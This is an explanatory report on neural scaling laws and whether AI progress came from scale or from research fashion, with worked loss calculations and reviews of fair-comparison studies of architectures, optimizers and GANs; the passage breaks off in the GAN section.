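# Scaling laws as the basis of AI progress, compared with research fashion

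## What a scaling law is, and what counts as fashion

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that predicts how a machine-learning model's error falls as the model gets more adjustable parameters, data or computing power. The best-known laws concern language models, which learn by predicting text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies that train these models fit the equation to small training runs, then use it to estimate the error of a large, expensive one.

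Some researchers cite scaling laws in arguing that model size, data and computing power explain AI's progress better than its long succession of methods does. The strongest version of this view is that much of that succession was fashion. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the related but milder claim that the varied techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the product of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

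### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts the next tokens in text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. Developers first train the model on a large, broad collection of text, a stage called pretraining.

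The size of a training run is measured by the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens the model trains on (D) and the training compute (C), counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that made the subject famous, uses the rule of thumb that C is about 6 × N × D. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six.

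Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and their largest dataset had about 23 billion tokens, from some 16 billion words of web pages. Training that model once through that dataset would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a hundred thousand times as much.

### The loss of one sentence

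Loss is the measure of error that the laws predict. For language models it is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model, given the first word, assigns these (invented) probabilities to the rest:

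| Text so far | True next word | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 6.91, and dividing by three gives a loss of 2.30. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero, while one that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of about 10.8.

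If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and changes nothing else, the loss drops to 2.07. Because the loss is logarithmic, raising a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers it by the same amount as raising the probability from 0.5 to 1, so a model can reduce its loss a lot by giving rare words slightly higher probabilities.

Researchers measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model could do well on its training text by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens, about 3% of their collection. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026, all measured on one fixed held-out dataset drawn from its own code. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives the approximate losses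 as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These models therefore assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Such figures are comparable only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Code is far more predictable than casual remarks, and longer tokens mean that each prediction covers more text and so involves more uncertainty. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a worry that OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

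### The power law

The general form is short:

loss = irreducible loss + constant × scale^(−exponent)

"Scale" can stand for parameters, tokens or compute. The irreducible loss is what would remain with unlimited resources. It is above zero for ordinary text, because a person who has written "I really like" might go on in any number of ways and no predictor can know which. The rest is the reducible loss, and it follows a power law: multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always multiplies the reducible loss by a fixed factor. Moving the irreducible part to the left and taking logarithms gives

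log(loss − irreducible loss) = log(constant) − exponent × log(scale)

which is the equation of a straight line. On log-log axes, where equal steps along either axis are equal multiplications, the reducible loss runs downhill in a line whose steepness is the exponent. The constant sets how high the line sits.

Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. With an exponent of 0.1, halving it would take 1,024 times the compute, and with 0.5 it would take 4 times.

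If the irreducible loss is 1 and the total loss is 3, the reducible part is 2. Multiplying compute by ten lowers the total to 2.78, and multiplying it by a million lowers it to 2. On log-log axes, a plot of the total would flatten as it neared 1, so the irreducible loss has to be subtracted first to get a straight line.

Whether this counts as good scaling depends on one's standards and budget. Ord notes that GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, the two steps together would cut reducible loss by about 35%. He calls the laws impressively smooth and long-lasting, but sees them as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He attributes AI companies' enthusiasm to the room they saw for spending more. Even when the return is small, being able to predict it is very useful to someone about to pay for a training run.

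The exponent is less certain than two decimal places suggest. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without an irreducible term, so their 0.05 describes the whole loss, although they expected the trend to flatten before the loss reached zero. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving the term out can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of 0.044 without the term and 0.065 with it for the same training runs. A curve with two exponents, about 0.115 for small models and about 0.032 for large ones, fitted those runs better than either single-exponent curve. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of how scaling laws are fitted, found that the choice of equation, the training set-up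 and the fitting procedure can all change the result.

A scaling law's exponent holds only for the family of models and the range over which it was measured. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes a power-law stretch between two plateaus. With very little data, a model can do no better than a best guess, and with a great deal, it approaches the irreducible loss. Increasing only parameters or only data also stops helping after a while. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model with too few parameters cannot represent all it could learn from its data, and one with too little data has undertrained parameters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scaling argument, wrote in Fortune (2025) that scaling laws are not universal laws like gravity. He is right, because they are measured regularities that can fail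 outside the measured range.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that "scaling works" may mean any of three things. The narrowest is that loss falls predictably with scale. A researcher can test this by fitting a curve to small runs, using it to predict the loss of a larger run, and then training the larger one. Kaplan and colleagues reported a steady trend over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

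The claim that abilities improve as loss falls goes beyond the scaling law itself. The formula has no term for arithmetic, translation or programming, and a model could in principle lower its loss by getting better at punctuation and stock phrases. Marcus has argued since 2022 that predicting words differs from the deep comprehension that AI needs. Raschka grants that loss does not measure success at tasks, but finds it striking how well it tracks the performance that people perceive. They could both be right about the general trend and still leave the details open. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

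Abilities can also improve without a fall in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with public parameters. He compared models of equal pretraining loss on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their scores rose over time about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). He attributes the rise mainly to better training after pretraining, and is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. So loss is at best one of the things that abilities track. For ill-posed problems, which lack a unique answer or an agreed measure of success, it is harder even to define what it would mean for ability to track loss.

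The broadest claim is the historical one that the field's progress came mainly from scale. No scaling curve can establish this. If every laboratory's budget had stayed flat since 2012, loss might still fall with scale exactly as the formula predicts, but all actual progress would have come from something else. Testing the claim requires estimating how much compute and data grew, how much methods improved, and how much each contributed. Ord cites early 2025 estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends. Compute for large models was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these amount to twelvefold annual growth in "effective" compute, with about 40% of it (on a logarithmic scale) due to algorithms. On these estimates, scale contributed more than methods, but not by enough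 to make methods unimportant.

### A testable definition of fashion

If methods matter that much, we need to distinguish those that helped from those that were merely popular. It is easy to dismiss a method as fashion in hindsight, so the term needs a definition that lets evidence contradict the label. In this report, a method is in fashion if it spreads without evidence that it is better than its rivals given equal data, compute and tuning, and out of fashion if researchers abandon it without evidence that it is worse.

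The conditions on data and compute follow from the power law. A new method tested on a bigger model or a larger dataset will probably beat the old one even if it is no better, because the extra scale lowers the loss by itself. Tuning matters too, because the result of a training run depends on settings that researchers choose, such as how far each update moves the parameters, and on random numbers. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 5 runs will be 1.2 points above the mean, and the best of 100 runs will be 2.5 points above it. If a team runs its own method 100 times and its rival's 5 times, then compares the best scores, its own method will appear 1.3 points better on average.

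Readers of the literature often had no way to spot this. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) looked at more than ten papers that reported results on one reading-comprehension test. None used a statistical test or a confidence interval, and most gave the score of the best single model without reporting how many experiments were run. Of 194 papers at a leading deep-learning conference in 2017, 174 had a section on experiments and 11 used any term related to hypothesis testing. That count came from a rough keyword search, and it shows missing evidence, which is what the definition concerns, rather than wrong conclusions. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) add in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that many of the flaws they saw in the field's papers had recurred in cycles through the history of AI.

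Kaplan and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they tested the shape of their models. They held the number of parameters fixed and varied the proportions, and a short, wide model came within 3% of the loss of a much deeper one. They concluded that shape matters very little. With an exponent of 0.05, a 3% difference in loss is equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. That is small next to the millionfold ranges on their charts, but it would matter to anyone paying for the compute.

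Even a fair comparison at one size can mislead, because methods can differ in the exponent as well as in the constant. Suppose a new method's reducible loss starts 10% higher than the established method's but falls with an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05. The new method has higher loss until the scale has grown about 14,000-fold, and lower loss after that. A small trial would give researchers evidence for dropping it, but only for small models, so a better test compares the two loss curves across the full range of scales.

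The definition depends on the evidence people had at the time, so a method can spread as a fashion and later prove useful, and a good idea can go out of fashion. Attitudes to scale have also been subject to fashion. Ord writes that before the 2020s, most AI researchers were looking for new architectures, and the idea that scale alone might be enough was "unfashionable and seen as simplistic".

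## Early learning curves and the bitter lesson, 1993–2019

The evidence that error falls predictably with more data was already decades old when scale was still unfashionable. In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were training neural networks to read handwritten digits. Training one classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on their full collection could take weeks, and they had many more candidate designs than they had time to train. Training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best would be faster, but Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) explained in *Learning Curves* why this can pick the wrong one. They sketched three classifiers whose error curves cross, so that the one with the lowest error at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for any collection larger than 15,000.

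Their remedy was to measure a classifier at several moderate sizes and extrapolate. They tracked its error on new examples (test error), which falls as the training set grows, and its error on the examples it trained on (training error), which rises because a larger set is harder to fit. They modelled the two as approaching a common level, a, from opposite sides:

test error = a + b / D^α

training error = a − b / D^α

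Here D is the number of training examples, b is a constant and α is the exponent. The two errors sum to 2a for any D. Their difference is 2b / D^α, which is a straight line on log-log axes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test and training errors are 12% and 4% at 1,000 examples, and 10% and 6% at 4,000. Both pairs sum to 16%, so a is 8%. The difference halves from 8 points to 4 when the data quadruples, so the exponent is 0.5. At 64,000 examples the difference should be 1 point and the test error 8.5%.

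One of the first uses of a scaling curve was to show that a new architecture was worth having. Cortes and colleagues studied a modified version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits. They used three measurements on small parts of a collection of 60,000 digits to predict that, with the full collection, the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. The prediction justified three weeks of training, and the measured error was close to it.

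### A billion words

Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker, and had to decide whether to work on new algorithms, better features or more data. They tried more data first, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). Their task was to pick the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the correct answers without hand labelling, so they could collect a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained four methods on growing portions of it. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of words, all the way to a billion.

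In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill compared five methods. The worst, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best trained on one million. A trivial method that mostly counted which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill saw no reason to believe that the field's usual comparisons, on less than a million words, would hold for larger training sets. They advised researchers to spend more effort collecting data and less comparing methods on small collections. Even at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora, the average training set had hardly grown between 1995 and 2000.

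Banko and Brill also found limits to what more data could do. They examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of cases, the informative word had never appeared in training, which more data could fix. In 42%, the nearby words that the method used were not enough to determine the answer, and only a method that used more of the context could help. The extra data also needed correct labels. When they let their classifiers label extra text automatically, accuracy in choosing between "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 83.4% and then fell, while a billion correctly labelled words gave 90.2%.

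### Four domains

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu asked whether such curves were a general feature of neural networks. They took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, starting from as little as a ten-thousandth of the data, and searched for the best model size for each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

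Every task gave a power law. The last column below follows from the exponents, assuming that the lines continue that far:

| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | Cross-entropy | 0.066–0.070 | 20,000–36,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
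| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Wrong labels | 0.309 | 9 times |

Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so performance on real tasks was improving far more slowly than it suggested. But the measured exponents also depended on the metric and on how model size was chosen. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488. Translation models of fixed size gave exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 as their error fell toward a floor, compared with 0.128 for the best model at each data size.

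Hestness and colleagues divided the full learning curve into three regions: an initial plateau, a power-law stretch, and a final plateau of irreducible error, which mislabelled examples can raise. Their image models, which chose among 1,000 labels, did no better than guessing until they had about 25 images per label. The researchers reached the final plateau only on toy problems.

The finding by Hestness and colleagues most relevant to research fashion is that better methods lowered the learning curve, but they found none that made it steeper. In word-level language modelling, they compared LSTMs (networks that read a text in order and carry a memory forward) with recurrent highway networks, which have a considerably different structure, and the slopes were nearly identical. Two very different speech recognisers also improved at the same rate. Changing the algorithm that adjusts the parameters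 lowered the error of a character-level model by about 5% and left the slope almost unchanged. They contrasted the predictable return on data and computation with architecture research, which they thought often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

This is good but limited evidence for the scale view. When the line is shallow, shifting it down slightly lowers error as much as adding a lot of data. With an exponent of 0.094, a 5% cut in error matches the effect of using about 1.7 times the data, and with an exponent of 0.066, a 10% cut matches about five times the data, at every point on the line. The range of designs was also narrow. All the word models were recurrent, which means they read one word after another. They did not include the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, which came out the same year.

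Hestness and colleagues inferred from the parallel lines that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets, which seems to contradict both Cortes and Banko. Much of the difference probably arises because Hestness's team picked a new model size for each amount of data, so no model ran out of capacity. When they held the size fixed, the curves flattened. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Comparisons on small datasets are therefore safest between methods whose models can be made larger as the data increases.

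### Size and data in one equation

Searching for the right model size at every step is expensive. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, looked for a formula that would make the search unnecessary. They trained models on six image datasets and three text datasets, at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each. With the data fixed, error fell as a power law in the number of parameters and then levelled off at a height that depended on the data. With the model fixed, more data had the same effect, down to a floor that depended on the model. A simple formula that behaves in both ways is a sum:

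error = a × D^(−α) + b × N^(−β) + c

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training words or images, and c the irreducible part of the error. A further factor, which matters only for very small runs, keeps the predicted error from exceeding that of random guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to image models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error of all the larger runs. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% for the image models and 0.5% for a text dataset.

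They also said that the extrapolation is "ill-posed" if the small runs are all close to random guessing, or if there are fewer measurements than constants to fit. In either case, many different curves match the measurements but disagree about the large run.

The sum is useful for budgeting. If the data term contributes 0.20 to the error and the parameter term 0.02, even an infinitely large model would lower the error by only 0.02, so the money should go on data. Since the cost of training grows with N × D, Rosenfeld and colleagues could work out the cheapest way to reach a given error, which is where α times the data term equals β times the parameter term. Kaplan and colleagues studied the same trade-off for language models a few months later. The largest text model behind the 2019 formula had only about 41 million parameters, so nobody yet knew whether the formula would hold for training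 runs expensive enough to make such planning worthwhile.

### Sutton's argument

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Its premise is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Programs with a lot of hand-built knowledge are then less able to use it, because the knowledge has made them more complicated.

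He gives four main cases:

- In chess, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game dismissed this as brute force.
- In Go the same thing happened about 20 years later, with search joined by learning from games that the program played against itself.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Neural networks later went further in the same direction.
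- In computer vision, hand-designed detectors of edges and other features gave way to neural networks with much less built in.

Sutton draws a pattern from these examples. Built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but it later plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. He concludes that people should build in only the methods for discovering things, not what they have already discovered.

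In the terms of Cortes and colleagues, the knowledge-based method starts with lower error but levels off at a higher error, so the curves cross. Sutton measured no such curves, and because he chose prominent cases that fit his argument, they don't show how often built-in knowledge survived. Banko and Brill's experiment fits his wording better than it fits the popular version of his argument, in which less human knowledge always wins. Their crudest method, which looked only at neighbouring words, fell behind at a billion words because it could not keep improving with more data. Its rivals used features that people had chosen, including parts of speech.

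If Sutton is right that built-in knowledge helped in the short term, most of the researchers who used it had evidence that it worked on the computers of their time. They were mistaken about future computers rather than following a fashion. The chess researchers who kept belittling search after search-based programs had won are a better example of fashion.

### Objections, including Sutton's own

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that the vision networks in Sutton's example work because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Training a network to learn this from scratch would take orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, assemble the training set and write the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to count the knowledge removed from the program but ignore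 the work that had moved elsewhere. Sutton had acknowledged that modern vision networks keep convolution, the design feature Brooks meant, so they disagree more about how much such choices matter than about the facts. The results of Hestness and colleagues give some support to both, since design choices rarely changed the slope but could help as much as having several times more data.

Brooks also disputed Sutton's premise that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would keep making computation more plentiful. He argued that Moore's law was slowing and that only very large companies could still pay for the biggest training runs, which he thought unsustainable. Compute for large models nevertheless kept growing, as Sutton had forecast, by about fourfold a year on the estimates that Ord cites. That is much faster than Moore's law, Sutton's explanation for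 the growth, so a good part of it must have come from bigger budgets.

Language models are a harder case, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, suggests that they may work because of the scale of both human data and computation. If so, they are weak evidence for the bitter lesson's advice to do without human knowledge.

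Sutton has his own doubts about language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run short of human data and lose to systems that learn from the results of their own actions. He cites as a precedent AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor, AlphaGo, by dropping human knowledge and learning only from its own play. He also objects that a model trained to imitate text has no goal, and so no standard for which response is right.

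Patel answered that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the world works. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said that in practice researchers always get locked into it. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask argues that imitation saves a huge amount of computation, which is Sutton's own concern, because starting from nothing would mean rediscovering what evolution and culture have already worked out. So far, AI has developed as Patel proposed. Pachocki describes current AI as starting with a trained predictor, which other techniques then harness.

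Sutton still argues that the key to true AI is agents that keep learning after deployment, as he did in a lecture reported by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). He will count it as another instance of the bitter lesson if such agents replace language models, but many others will say the same if language models stay ahead, since these models scale with computation. To rule out either reading, someone would have to say in advance how much human knowledge a general method may contain. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

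## Improvements that vanished in fair comparisons, 2017–2021

From 2017 on, several teams reran published methods under comparable conditions, providing measurements that Sutton's argument lacked. Many of the reported improvements shrank or disappeared.

### A 1997 network catches up

The standard language model of the mid-2010s was the LSTM, a design from 1997, and newer recurrent networks were beating it on benchmarks. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the new designs deserved the credit. They compared the LSTM with the recurrent highway network and with NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Each network got the same number of parameters, and a tuning program searched for its best training settings, which took thousands of runs. These are the perplexities on Penn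 Treebank, a small standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters (lower is better):

| Network | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues judged from repeated runs that a gap of 1.0 was a reliable difference. The LSTM's lead was larger on a second dataset. On a third, it was roughly level with the highway network, although they cut training short on that dataset. They think the highway network gained less from tuning because its inventors had already tuned it well.

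In their essay on troubling trends, Lipton and Steinhardt describe a common way that researchers misattribute gains. A team changes several things at once, doesn't test which helped, and credits the most interesting one when the gain came from tuning. The remedy is an ablation, which removes the changes one at a time.

Melis and colleagues also tested their own LSTM without each of two recent techniques. Perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2 without shared word representations for input and output, and to 64.5 without a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation. Both effects were larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs. New methods had therefore helped a great deal, but the gains came from techniques other than the architectures that the papers had advertised.

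### Thirteen years of metric learning

In metric learning, a network learns to place images of the same kind close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. The methods differ mainly in the formula that training minimises. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive formula of 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found several reasons to doubt this:

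- One widely cited paper started from a stronger image network than its rivals had used. Before any metric learning, that network already found the right species of bird 49% of the time, against 41% for the rivals' network.
- Most papers tuned their methods on the test images, so their scores partly reflected a good fit to that particular test.
- The old formulas had been badly set up in an influential 2016 comparison, and most later papers copied its low scores instead of rerunning them.

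Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 formulas, one of them also with an added method for selecting examples. They used the same starting network, image processing and optimizer throughout, gave each method 50 rounds of automated tuning on separate images, and averaged ten final runs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the right kind:

| Formula | Birds | Cars | Products |
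|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 51 | 47 | 51 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68 | 82 | 73 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67 | 86 | 76 |
| SoftTriple (2019) | 67 | 84 | 76 |
| FastAP (2019) | 63 | 78 | 73 |

The 2006 formula scored highest on the bird images. On cars and products, the best newer formulas beat it by three or four points, which on cars is about a fifth of the remaining errors. That is some progress, but only a small fraction of what the papers had claimed. The ranking also depended on the training set-up. FastAP matched the 2006 formula on birds when each update used 256 images instead of 32.

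### Changes to the transformer

Researchers proposed dozens of changes to the transformer in the three years after its introduction, but few caught on. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They built more than 40 variants of a 223-million-parameter model, keeping either the parameter count or the computation about the same where possible. They trained each variant on web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarising and question answering, and separately on translation.

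Most of the variants did not help. Those that did were mostly small changes, changes that added parameters or computation, or ideas first developed in the codebase the team was using. The success of the last group suggests that implementation details can decide whether an idea works. To rule out its own mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct.

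The surviving gains look small, but matching them by scale alone would take a lot of compute. SwiGLU, a change to the function inside each layer, lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 with no extra computation. If the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured also applied here, matching that gain by scale alone would take about 1.7 times the compute. The Switch Transformer, which has five times as many parameters but uses only some of them for each token, reached 1.758 with nearly the same computation. Matching that would take about 2.4 times the compute under the same assumption.

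Narang and colleagues defined an equal comparison differently from Melis and colleagues. They gave almost every variant the same settings, arguing that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. To test this, they made an exception for the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly, and tried 25 configurations of it. Only two improved on its original loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. But the shared settings came from earlier work on ordinary transformers, so they probably favoured the baseline.

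Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with 19 newer changes. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models and scored them on 12 tests of ability. Two changes were significantly better than the baseline after correction for the number of comparisons, and one of them broke down in training at 3 billion parameters.

That result may understate how much the changes help. Seven of the more promising changes completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven changes look better than they were.

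Two changes that passed the 2021 test, SwiGLU and a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside the network, are now standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen. Most of the changes that failed never became widely used. So for the transformer, fashion affected what researchers published more than what they used.

### Optimizers under equal tuning

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most language models have used AdamW, a version of Adam, which sets a separate step size for each parameter. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer reaches the same loss with half the training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many of these claims relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied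 recipe for a model of 100 million parameters, tuning only AdamW's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, doubled training speed, about the same gain as most of the new optimizers were claimed to offer.

They tuned every optimizer one setting at a time until nothing improved, then used a scaling law to compare them. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different numbers of tokens. From the curve, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival's final loss, and divided that by the number the rival had used. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, such as Muon, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. Their speedup fell from about 1.3 or 1.4 times at the smallest size to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved scores on tests of ability. A curve fitted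 to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that poor tuning caused much of the shrinkage. The best learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero) change as a model gets wider. Large models are too expensive to tune directly, so researchers extrapolate these settings from small models. With better extrapolation rules, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With poor rules, the advantage vanished quickly as the models grew. Poor tuning can therefore hide a real gain at large scale as well as create a false one at small scale.

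Work from 2026 mostly supports a real but modest gain from Muon. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that using Muon was equivalent to training on 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens over most of the range of training lengths tested. Microsoft has used Muon to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If such gains persist, producing the threefold annual improvement in algorithms that Ord cites would take three or four of them a year.

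The same pattern has already recurred among Muon's successors. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, proposed Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed, and reported a further speed-up of 20–30%. A month later, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) showed that changing Muon's learning-rate schedule could reproduce the training behaviour of an optimizer of this type. In *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), most of the gain from another variant disappeared once the baseline was tuned equally, but the small remainder grew with model size. The test used models with at most 15 million active parameters, so this growth justifies a larger test but is weak evidence about frontier models.

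### GANs, from triumph to neglect

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, test both halves of the definition of fashion, because researchers adopted them quickly and later largely dropped them. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. Researchers soon proposed many alternative training formulas that were supposedly more stable or produced better images.

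Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven of these formulas on four image datasets, using essentially one network design. They tried 100 random choices of settings for each formula on each dataset, then retrained the best version of each 50 times. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses an image classifier's features to compare the statistics of real and generated images. Lower scores are better. Nearly all the formulas could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and a worse formula could beat a better one if it was tuned much more. They found no evidence that any of the alternatives consistently beat a formula from Goodfellow's original paper.

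The word "consistently" matters because Lucic and colleagues did find differences between the formulas. On photographs of celebrities, the original formula scored 55.0, where lower scores are better. The Wasserstein GAN, a 2017 alternative, scored 41.3, and a modified version of it scored 30.0. But the modified version was three times worse than the original on handwritten digits. The unmodified Wasserstein GAN matched or beat the original's average on all four datasets, so Lucic and colleagues may have understated its advantage. They also warned that larger networks and harder images might produce bigger differences.

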